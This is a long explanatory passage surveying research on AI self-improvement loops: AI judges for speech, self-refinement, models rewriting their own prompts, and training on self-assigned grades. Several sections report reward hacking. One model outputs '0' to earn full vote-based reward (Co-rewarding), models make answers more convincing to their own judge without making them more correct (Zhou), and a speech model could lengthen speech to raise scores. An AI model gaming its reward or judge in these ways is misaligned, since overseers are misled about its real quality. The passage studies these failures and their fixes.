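Asking a general-purpose AI model to rate naturalness has worked poorly, though it would be cheaper than training a special judge. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five rated examples and asked it to score synthetic conversations. Its scores had a correlation of −0.05 with human ratings on one set and 0.14 on another, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The human raters didn't agree perfectly with each other either. When the researchers split them into two groups, the groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.53.

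The Meta team then trained its own judge on human ratings. A program measured the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel, and a language model wrote explanations linking these measurements to people's ratings. An audio model learned to produce both the explanation and the rating from the sound alone. Its ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.40 on the first set and 0.47 on the second, which came from a speech system not used in its training.

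Meta used this judge to train a conversational speech model on 9,200 spoken prompts. In blind comparisons, people found the new version more natural in 82% of cases and the old version in 12%, with the rest tied. A judge that agrees with people only moderately can evidently still be useful, because training averages its scores over thousands of recordings.

Cai and colleagues built a judge that compares each recording with a human reading of the same sentence. They ranked six speech systems in a blind listening study, put the human recordings at the top, and trained the judge to reproduce that order. They also shortened the pauses in some recordings and trained the judge to score those lower. A model could then raise its score by speaking for longer, so the team penalised recordings more than 35% longer than the human one.

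Blind listeners rated the model trained with this judge substantially higher, whereas the word-error and similarity rewards had not improved listeners' ratings. The new model's average error rate in nine languages also fell, from 5.01% to 4.86%. But the judge needs a human recording of every training sentence. Cai and colleagues note that the method can make a speech pattern more or less common but can't teach one that the model never produces. The transcription loop had the same limit with rare words.

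### REAL-Judge

A rating gives little help to a developer who wants to know what went wrong. Song and colleagues therefore trained a judge, REAL-Judge, to point to the moments in a recording that explain its preference. Its training examples came from a panel of other AI models, in four steps:

1. Two audio models independently compare two recordings of the same sentence.
2. A third model marks when each character occurs, so that the comments refer to the same moments.
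3. A language model looks for disagreements and asks the audio models to listen again to the disputed parts.
4. The language model writes a report with a final preference, and the researchers discard the report if human listeners preferred the other recording.

This left 11,947 reports. The researchers used them to fine-tune MiMo-Audio, a model that accepts sound, so that it could write such a report by itself. They also inserted a time marker into its audio input every two seconds, which raised its accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

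| Judge | Obvious differences | Subtle differences |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio before training | 68.42% | 53.95% |
| REAL-Judge | 84.43% | 65.36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.83% | 67.31% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 79.82% | 67.63% |

The figures show how often each judge chose the recording that people preferred. Training added 16.01 points on the obvious pairs and 11.41 on the subtle ones, where the untrained model had done little better than chance. REAL-Judge was slightly behind Gemini and Qwen on the subtle pairs, but a two-point gap means little with only 207 pairs. It was still wrong about a third of the time, on pairs where at least seven of ten people had agreed.

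Song and colleagues also used the judge to rank four speech systems, and its ranking matched people's. But it understated one system's win rate by 14.6 points and overstated another's by 13.4. The team has not yet used REAL-Judge to train a speech model, so nobody knows what the model would learn to exploit in it.

### What the automatic judges miss

In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) broke naturalness into ten parts and tested which of them automatic judges detect. They made 860 synthetic recordings, half of them with a deliberate flaw. The flaws included a wrong sound, stress on the wrong syllable, a pause in the wrong place ("I dropped my, keys") and a euphoric voice announcing a dog's death. Three linguists labelled every recording.

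The team tested four programs that predict listeners' ratings, the kind of judge that the reverse-inference loop relied on. The programs responded to glitches and often to odd speaking speeds, but none reliably detected wrong sounds, misplaced syllable stress or badly placed pauses. One program's score for "production complexity" was higher for recordings with glitches, so a loop that used that score as a reward could add glitches.

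Four language models that accept audio had different weaknesses. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was given the transcript and simply asked about naturalness, it detected five of the ten kinds of flaw to a statistically significant degree, though its correlations with the linguists' judgments were only 0.23 to 0.41. Without the transcript, it detected none. A detailed description of the ten parts helped both Gemini models notice word-level errors. But when the team asked for ten separate scores, two of the four models gave top marks to almost everything.

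The flaws were artificial and mostly in short, isolated sentences. Bamgbose and colleagues expect natural errors to be subtler, which would make these results optimistic. The linguists also disagreed too much about some qualities to give a judge a clear standard to learn. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.82 on syllable stress but only 0.47 on intonation and 0.46 on expressiveness.

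### A hobbyist's experiment with no human ratings

*Soprano iteration* (2026) describes a hobbyist's attempt in April 2026 to produce a voice like that of Tony Soprano, the television mobster. The attempt cost less than a dollar. One Gemini model generated speech from a written description of the voice. A second Gemini model scored the audio out of 10 and suggested changes to the description. No human listeners rated the results, so the scores reflect only the second model's judgments.

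In the first version, the program added all the critic's suggestions to the description. The first two attempts scored 3 and the third scored 4. The critic suggested heavy breathing after the first attempt, but by the third it judged the breathing exaggerated.

The second version began by trying five ready-made base voices with the same description. The original voice scored 3 again, and the best of the others scored 5. The program then tested changes to one part of the description at a time and kept those that helped. This raised the score to 6, and the program stopped when no further change improved it.

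Two of the three points came from choosing a different ready-made voice, and rewriting the description added the other. The same critic suggested the changes and scored the result, using only whole numbers. The loop saved the new description but didn't change either model's weights.

### Is the speech loop AI improving itself?

In the transcription loop, Whisper and the intended text provide an external check. For naturalness, the judge is either a group of people or a model trained on their ratings.

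Each round trains the speech model on its own filtered recordings, which changes its weights. This is self-improvement in a real but limited sense, because people still choose the sentences, the recogniser, the selection rule and the training method, and these stay the same from one round to the next.

Nobody has shown that one round of self-improvement makes the next easier. Asaria and colleagues ran three rounds, but their test was too small to establish any gain over a single round. Shin also ran three, and listeners preferred the speech from the second round to the speech from the third.

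*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes each round as an "improver" that takes the current system and feedback and produces the next system. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the improver gets better too. In the speech loop, the system is the set of weights, and most of the improver is ordinary software that stays fixed.

However, the speech model also supplies the recordings for the next round, so it is part of the system that improves it. A better model produces usable recordings more often, so the next round needs slightly fewer attempts. It also leaves fewer mistakes to learn from, and those that remain tend to be harder to fix.

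*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "recursive gain" as a system helping to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. To test for this in speech, researchers could have the original and improved models each generate training recordings on the same budget, then train identical copies of one model on the two sets and compare them on a held-out test. If the copy trained on the improved model's recordings did better, that would show a gain from one round, but the criterion for recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from each system to the next. None of these speech studies ran the comparison.

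In a stronger form of recursion, the improved speaker would have to produce a better judge or training method. Twister's design comes close, because its synthetic speech trains a better recogniser, which could then judge the next speaker. Shen and colleagues propose training the speaker and judge together, as others have done for reasoning models. Both ideas are still plans. Even with such a loop, people would need to check the speech occasionally, because a speaker and judge that train each other could settle on speech that scores well but that nobody likes.

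### A broader and a narrower use of the term

Whether any of this counts as "recursive self-improvement" depends partly on convention. A workshop on the subject at ICLR (2026), a machine learning conference, covered loops that update weights, rewrite prompts or adjust robot controllers. That range easily includes both the speech loop and the hobbyist's prompt. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a classification by Yampolskiy that also covers both. In this classification, recursive self-improvement is "weak" when systems improve within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, and "strong" when they improve their own capacity to improve.

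There are practical reasons to use the term broadly. Small loops have the same problems as ambitious ones, including unreliable judges, reward hacking and gains that fade, and they are much cheaper to study. The mouth clicks in an emotional voice are easy to hear, but a similar failure could be harder to detect in a system doing research. With a broad term, we also don't have to decide exactly when a loop becomes recursive, which is difficult when one system may improve its outputs first and its methods later.

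Supporters of a narrower use of the term worry about what people will infer from it. Liu and colleagues stress that a system can keep getting better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. Someone who hears that a speech model improves itself recursively may assume that its progress will speed up, which nobody has shown. Anthropic also connects full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, with a greater risk of humans losing control. Using the same term for a voice model that now skips fewer syllables makes that warning harder to take seriously.

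*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) has a middle category, "persistent system adaptation", that fits the speech loop better. In this category, changes carry over into later use. The paper reserves "recursive development" for systems that modify how they generate, evaluate or accept future changes. By these definitions, the speech loop is self-improvement, and it would become recursive if its better voice led to a better judge or a better training method.

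## A language model that rewrites its own drafts

The same language model can draft an email, list what is wrong with it and write a better version. Unlike the speech loops, this loop usually has no reference text to compare the result with, so it relies on the model's own evaluation of its work.

### Draft, criticise, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out what became the standard procedure:

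1. The model writes a first draft.
2. A second prompt asks the same model for specific feedback on what to change and how.
3. A third prompt gives the model its draft and the feedback, and asks for a revision.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to four rounds, or until the feedback contains a signal to stop.

In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow and that the program could use the formula N(N + 1) ÷ 2 instead, which the next version did.

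The results for GPT-4 on six of the seven tasks show how much the gains varied:

| Task | First draft | After revision | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4% | 74.6% | Comparisons won |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8% | 36.2% | Comparisons won |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4% | 56.0% | Comparisons won |
| Writing with 20–30 required concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% | Concepts included |
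| Making programs faster | 27.3% | 36.0% | Programs improved |
| School maths problems | 92.9% | 93.1% | Problems solved |

In the first three rows, people or GPT-4 compared the two versions directly, and some comparisons ended in ties.

Maths scores barely improved because the model rarely found its own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its maths answers was "everything looks good". When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

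The gains also shrank from round to round. Averaged across three models, the share of required concepts rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, then 46.7%, then 49.7% over three rounds. The gains were 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points, roughly halving each time. If that pattern continued, the score would level off at around 53%.

### Why another team found that revision made answers worse

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision on questions with a single correct answer. They found that earlier studies had reported large gains partly because the researchers checked each answer against the answer key and stopped revising once it was right. Huang and colleagues ran the loop both with and without the key:

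| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *s* the chance that revision spoils a correct answer, and *f* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Revision raises accuracy only if

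(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × *s*

GPT-4 began with 95.5% of the maths answers correct, or about 21 for every wrong one. To break even, it had to be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. The answer key reduces *s*, the chance of spoiling a correct answer, to zero, so every fix raises the score, even a lucky guess.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined the task with required concepts. The original first prompt had not clearly asked the model to include all of them, but the feedback step had. When they put that request in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the concepts in one attempt, and revision lowered the figure to 75.1%. For this task, at least, much of the reported gain had come from clearer instructions.

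The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that unaided revision did little or nothing for maths, and most of the large gains in *Self-Refine* came from tasks where people's preferences decide which version is better. Huang and colleagues accept that revision may improve style or safety, because models are better at judging those than at judging their own reasoning.

These experiments used models from 2023, and practice has changed since. According to Chen and colleagues, almost every new revision system in their survey uses an outside signal, such as a program's output or a retrieved document. Some developers also train models to revise, with a reward for correct answers, so the external check happens during training.

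### Ten rounds with no new information

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran the ten-round experiment mentioned earlier, using small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions, and half used only self-criticism.

DeVilling measured new information mainly by edit distance, the amount of editing needed to turn one version into the next. The average fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds of self-criticism to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

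The drop in changes doesn't by itself show that the loop failed, because a model that had fixed every mistake would also make fewer changes. Accuracy is better evidence, and on arithmetic and code it stayed flat or fell slightly while the models kept rewording their answers.

In the other sequences, the model received one outside check, such as a calculation or fact, in round three. The models then changed their answers 28% more in round four than in round two, but this does not show that the answers got better. DeVilling did not test larger models, which may behave differently.

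### Revision makes translations smoother

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Each model translated a long passage and then revised it sentence by sentence for up to four rounds. In a study covering more than a million words, professional translators rated the results from four of the models. The table shows how their ratings, on scales of 0 to 100, changed when the prompt asked only for a better translation.

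| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

The revised translations were more fluent for all four models and slightly less accurate for three, but still better overall. In a separate comparison of DeepSeek-V3's German and Spanish translations, translators preferred the revised version's fluency in 76.5% of passages and the original's in 2.0%. For accuracy, they preferred the revised version in 50.0% and the original in 15.7%, but this advantage came almost entirely from the Spanish translations.

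Tan and colleagues then had each model revise the other's drafts, and used an AI judge to score the results out of 100. A draft by the weaker model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 64.8. Four rounds of its own revision raised the score to 67.6, whereas DeepSeek-V3's revisions raised it to as much as 88.3. One revision by Qwen lowered the score of DeepSeek's draft from 85.7 to 75.9.

A model therefore seems to revise any text towards what it would have written itself. Its own drafts are already close to that, so it has little room to improve them. These models were also no more likely to change the words they had been least confident about, whereas a human editor looks for doubtful passages.

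### Does feedback help more than trying again?

Programs offer a better test of feedback because a computer can run them and report what went wrong. But a second attempt may succeed by luck, as it often did with the speech model. A fair experiment has to compare revision with the same number of fresh attempts.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) ran this comparison on three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The study used 290 cases in which a model had already failed a programming problem eight times. Each model then made four more attempts under each of several conditions. A solution counted only if it also passed tests the model had never seen.

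| What the model saw before trying again | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Only the original problem | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program and the facts from the failed test | 26 |

The generic advice was a placebo with the same layout and number of bullet points as the real feedback, but no information about the error. The facts from the test did better than the placebo, so their content seems to have helped. Showing the model only its failed program made results worse, perhaps because it drew the model back to the same mistake. Adding the facts made up for this, but only matched the results of starting afresh, which requires the model to read less text.

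A tie in one experiment doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, and the advantage over the placebo reversed in a small separate sample. Larger models may also make better use of feedback. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 solved 10 or 11 of 15 hard programming tasks at the first attempt, 13 after self-criticism and 14 after feedback from running the code. Using feedback from running the code also took about 60% fewer tokens than self-criticism. But each figure comes from a single run, and the test didn't include fresh attempts for comparison.

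Another design varies what the critic knows. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a "student" model attempts a problem, and a "teacher" model comments on each wrong attempt without giving the answer. The researchers can give the teacher extra information about the task or withhold the results of running the code, which lets them separate the effect of better information from the effect of another turn.

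Similar comparisons matter outside programming. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to school maths problems, which gave 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Changing it affects every later conversation, not just one task as a revised answer does. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts.

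Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted new instructions, tested them in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either saved them or ended the run. In some runs the model's task was to create a better version of itself, in others a happier one, and in the rest it could do whatever it chose. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54. All but one run had a limit of 20 saved versions.

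| Model | Runs it chose to end, out of 9 | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% |

The Claude models usually stopped after a few versions and ended with short prompts, one only eight words long. GPT-5.1's instructions grew throughout the longer runs, from about 800 words to 2,400 when the task was self-improvement. Grok-4 often added a single item, such as "health literacy", and described it as a genuine step forward. Gemini-3 Pro kept replacing one invented persona with another. GPT-4o went through 101 versions in the run without the limit, but its prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words as new phrases replaced old ones.

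To find out whether the changes helped, Stroganov had five of the models answer their own test questions under an old prompt and its replacement. Each model then compared its own two answers without being told which prompt had produced which. It did this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if it was the same both times.

| Model | New version better | Old version better | No consistent preference |
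|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o's rewriting had no detectable effect on its own judgments, and GPT-5.1 more often chose its older instructions over its newer ones. The Claude models did best, but nine of their eleven wins came from the first version, which replaced an empty prompt. Their later changes produced two wins, two losses and two cases with no consistent preference.

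These results are better evidence of when models stop than of whether their answers improve. No outside test measured the answers' quality, and each judge had the same weights as the model that wrote them. A model that stops early may have found a good prompt or missed the prompt's faults. None of the 631 notes that the models wrote to justify their decisions in the self-improvement runs mentioned that a single test conversation might be misleading. Stroganov discloses that Claude, made by the same company as two of the models in the study, helped write the paper.

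### What remains after the last round

Revising an answer can improve only that answer, and each round tends to help less than the one before. After revising a thousand reports, a model starts the next one with the same weights and is likely to make the same kinds of mistakes. The gains from revision alone therefore cannot compound, even when an external check makes every revision worthwhile.

More criticism won't necessarily solve this. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points to evidence that models often fail to correct an error even after someone has shown them where it is. In that case, the model needs a new ability or new information, which another round of revision doesn't provide.

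Rewritten instructions persist, and they could in principle make the model better at writing the next set. Stroganov's comparisons show no sign of this. Instructions mainly affect how a model uses abilities it already has. For the gains to last and build on each other, the system needs a step beyond revision, such as training the model on outputs that score well or keeping only the instructions that raise its score on an external test.

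## A language model that trains on its own grades

A model can make the gains from self-criticism last by training on its own grades. It writes several answers, grades them, and learns to produce more like the ones it graded highly. Because the same model writes and grades the answers, each round of training changes how it does both.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the version of this loop that much later work builds on. They started with Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Before the loop began, they trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with people's rankings. Each round then had four steps:

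1. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
3. It graded every answer out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times and averaged the grades.
4. Preference training used the answers with the highest and lowest grades as a pair, unless they tied.

| Version | Training added | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
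|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human answers only | not listed | 65.1% |
| 1 | Human answers and grading examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 6,942 further self-graded pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 decided which answers won. The last column shows how often the model put two answers in the same order as people did.

The model became a slightly better judge even though the self-graded pairs contained no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a form of instruction following, which the model was learning to do better. They describe the effect as "a kind of virtuous circle" but expect it to level off in practice.

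Two self-graded rounds can't show whether the gains compound. The win rate rose by 5.4 points and then 5.1, although the second round used nearly twice as many pairs. Agreement with people rose by 1.7 points and then 1.3, far less than the 13.6 points that the human grading examples had added. The results also don't separate the effect of a better judge from that of another round of training.

Some of the gain may come from longer answers, which AI judges tend to favour. The average answer more than doubled in length between versions 1 and 3. The researchers also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 requests, which suggests that length was not the whole explanation. The loop did little to improve reasoning, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

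### Grading the grades

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and two universities, had the model judge its own gradings as well as write and grade answers. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each request and graded each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, it compared pairs of its gradings and chose the one it judged more accurate in each pair. Preference training on these choices was meant to make it a better judge, while the usual training on answers continued.

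The researchers also ran the original loop on the same model for comparison. In both loops, they chose the shorter answer when grades were close, which kept the average length nearly constant. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length.

| Round | Grading answers only | Also grading the grades |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
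| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The new loop finished about 4 points ahead, but its gains varied from round to round without a clear trend. On a harder set of questions, the two loops finished at 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

The judge also drifted towards high scores. When the model compared two gradings with different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one. The model also became more likely to choose whichever grading it saw first.

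The researchers stopped training the judge after round 2 and trained only the answers in rounds 3 and 4. By the end, the judge's advantage had almost disappeared. When each loop's model picked its best and worst answers from a set of seven, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the new loop's choices and 64.4% of the original's.

### Why a model can learn from its own grades

These loops rely on the fact that recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. As a judge, it accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 54, and 30% of the wrong ones, which is 12. Of the 66 accepted answers, 54 are right, or 82%. If the model trains on the accepted answers, it therefore learns from better answers than it gives on average.

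If the judge accepted 90% of both kinds, it would keep 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, and the share of right answers would still be 60%. A stricter judge would not help either, unless it rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. In general, if *a* is the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

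share right after filtering = *a* × *t* ÷ (*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

The generation–verification gap is the quality of a model's outputs after it filters them minus their quality before. In the example, the gap is 22 points with the first judge and zero with the second.

If training copied the accepted answers perfectly and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the model would reach 82% after one round, 93% after two and 98% after three, with each round adding less than the one before. Even this is optimistic, because the judge may accept the 12 wrong answers that passed if it sees them again. If the trained model repeats them and the judge makes the same decisions, every answer passes and the second round adds nothing.

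### How soon the gap closes

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in seven series of language models. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each one. The researchers compared the accuracy of the answers the model accepted with the accuracy of all its answers.

The size of the gap depended on the task. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen-2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering added less than a percentage point. Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering raised this by 17 points. A sudoku is easy to check, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on these puzzles, apparently because they could not check their answers reliably.

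On maths problems, the smallest models had no useful gap. Among larger models, with some ways of judging, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with the computing power used in the original training. A more capable model can therefore gain more from judging itself.

But larger models did not keep improving for longer. Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school maths problems with models of 7 to 72 billion weights, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. For the two smallest models, accuracy in the first round rose by more than the gap could explain, because training had also taught them to put their answers in the expected format. Someone who looks only at accuracy can mistake this for better reasoning.

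Different checks can catch different mistakes. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three ways of judging gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used alone. Keeping only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65 points. Combining the checks improves the filter but adds no new information about which answers are right.

### Sharpening

A common explanation of these results is that training "sharpens" the model, so it gives its best existing answers more often but does not learn to produce answers it could not produce before.

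*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical version, in which the model grades an answer by the probability that it assigns to that answer. Training then moves probability towards the answers the model already favours. Suppose a model gives answer A to a question 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. In one form of this process, each round multiplies every share by itself and rescales the results to total 100%:

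| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |

If A is right, the model has become much more reliable without learning anything new about the question, but if B is right, it has almost stopped giving the correct answer.

Song and colleagues found signs that a model's answers become less varied when it repeatedly trains on its own grades. Over successive rounds, the chance of getting at least one right answer in a few attempts rose, but the chance of getting one in many attempts fell, because rare correct answers were disappearing along with the mistakes. Models trained on their own text more generally can also lose variety.

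Sharpening can still be useful, because a person who asks a question once will probably miss the best answer if the model gives it only once in a hundred attempts. But if the best answers are already among the model's outputs, the gain is limited, and reaching that limit does not raise it for the next round.

### Majority votes and confident mistakes

A model can also grade itself on maths problems that have no answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model writes several solutions to each problem and treats the most common final answer as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards the solutions that end in that answer. This should help as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

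When the vote picks a wrong answer, though, training reinforces that answer more strongly the more solutions share it. Suppose 12 of 16 solutions share a wrong answer, three reach the right one, and one gives something else. The 12 wrong solutions earn a full reward and the three right ones earn nothing, so 15 of the 16 rewards are incorrect. If only six solutions shared the wrong answer and five were right, 11 rewards would be incorrect.

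In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by deliberately adding errors to the rewards. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. They then trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several kinds of reward and tested it on six sets of competition and other difficult problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one right in eight attempts |
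|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's verdict on its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| The model's confidence | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Combined votes of two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training the model on its own grades cut its accuracy almost in half. Yuan and colleagues had seen gains from a similar reward, but they used everyday requests, ran only two rounds, and had first used human-ranked examples to teach their model to grade.

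The last column fits the sharpening account well. Even training on correct answers raised the chance of finding a right answer in eight attempts by less than a point, while average accuracy rose by 13 points. Majority voting also raised average accuracy, but it lowered that chance.

To address this, Tan and colleagues trained two models on different parts of the problem set and pooled their votes. They gave answers a smaller reward when the vote was split, and then merged the two models into one. The method recovered most of the benefit of an answer key, probably because two models are less likely to be confident in the same mistake.

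Majority voting with a single model can fail much more severely over a long training run. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a simplified version of this training, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 100%, whether that answer is right or wrong. This effect alone would leave accuracy at the share of questions whose most likely answer was right at the start. In practice, a model can also learn a shortcut that works for every question.

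*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that came to earn the maximum reward without giving correct answers. Its accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed almost to zero. In one case, the model worked through a problem correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer. The reward was based on a vote among the model's attempts, so if every attempt ends in "0", they all earn the full reward. To prevent this, the paper adds rephrased versions of the questions, which made training more stable. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, this method reached an average accuracy of 35.3%.

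Collapse also depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares several small models under long training, with eight answers to each question. Only a specialised maths model, tested on maths, remained stable when rewarded by majority vote, perhaps because its most common answer was right more often. When rewarded for its own confidence instead, it collapsed too, after about 200 training steps.

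Even a real gain may be weak evidence that the model can judge itself. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites studies in which scores rose under rewards unrelated to correctness, or because test questions had appeared in the training data. As of October 2026, researchers still disagreed about when training without correct answers works.

### Answers that become more convincing

A model can fool its own judge without a shortcut as obvious as "0". In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems for two rounds, using only the models' own verdicts as feedback. The models had to answer without working through the problem, which kept accuracy low and left many mistakes to exploit. Zhou checked the answers against a key that the judge never saw.

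For the 4-billion-weight model, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, but it accepted 65% of wrong answers before and 91% after. By the filtering formula, about 28% of accepted answers were right before training and 21% afterwards. The filter had become almost useless, since about 20% of answers were right without it.

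Other judges accepted the same mistakes. Zhou tested a panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed. In the most favourable of three runs, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. When the training reward came from the answer key instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

The damage was smaller when the model could already solve most of the problems. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the judge's acceptance rate ended only 9 to 13 points above true accuracy. That gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers.

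Zhou also found that, in this setting, making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the one being graded cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. Only telling the judge to recompute the answer had not worked, apparently because the answer being graded influenced its calculation.

The check depends on the judge being able to solve the problems, and here it could solve about 93% of them. On problems beyond its ability, its own answer would usually be wrong, so it would reject most correct answers too and leave little to learn from.

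### Training the judge

Improving the judge has become a large field of its own. It accounts for 318 of the 1,250 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues, and 82% of those date from 2026.

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) started from the observation that a model can often find a mistake if it has the correct solution. They gave Qwen3-8B a failed attempt and a reference solution and had it write a critique. They then trained a second copy to write the same kind of critique without the solution, and rewarded it for correctly accepting or rejecting attempts. The trained copy can judge attempts at new problems that have no reference solution.

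In the tests, a generator wrote a solution, the judge criticised it, and the generator tried again, for up to 20 rounds. The generator had failed the science problems in the first column on every initial attempt, and had solved those in the second column less than 20% of the time.

| Judge | Never solved before | Rarely solved before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
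| Trained | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The trained judge helped less in maths, where it raised accuracy on rarely solved problems from 20.6% to 27.4%. The judge stayed fixed during the tests in both subjects, so these gains come from better revision and do not yet change the generator.

Wu and Raghunathan then took a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside this loop, with a reward for a correct final answer. Its accuracy on the first attempt, with no judge present, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on rarely solved maths problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest ones. Spending the same extra computing power on ordinary training produced no improvement.

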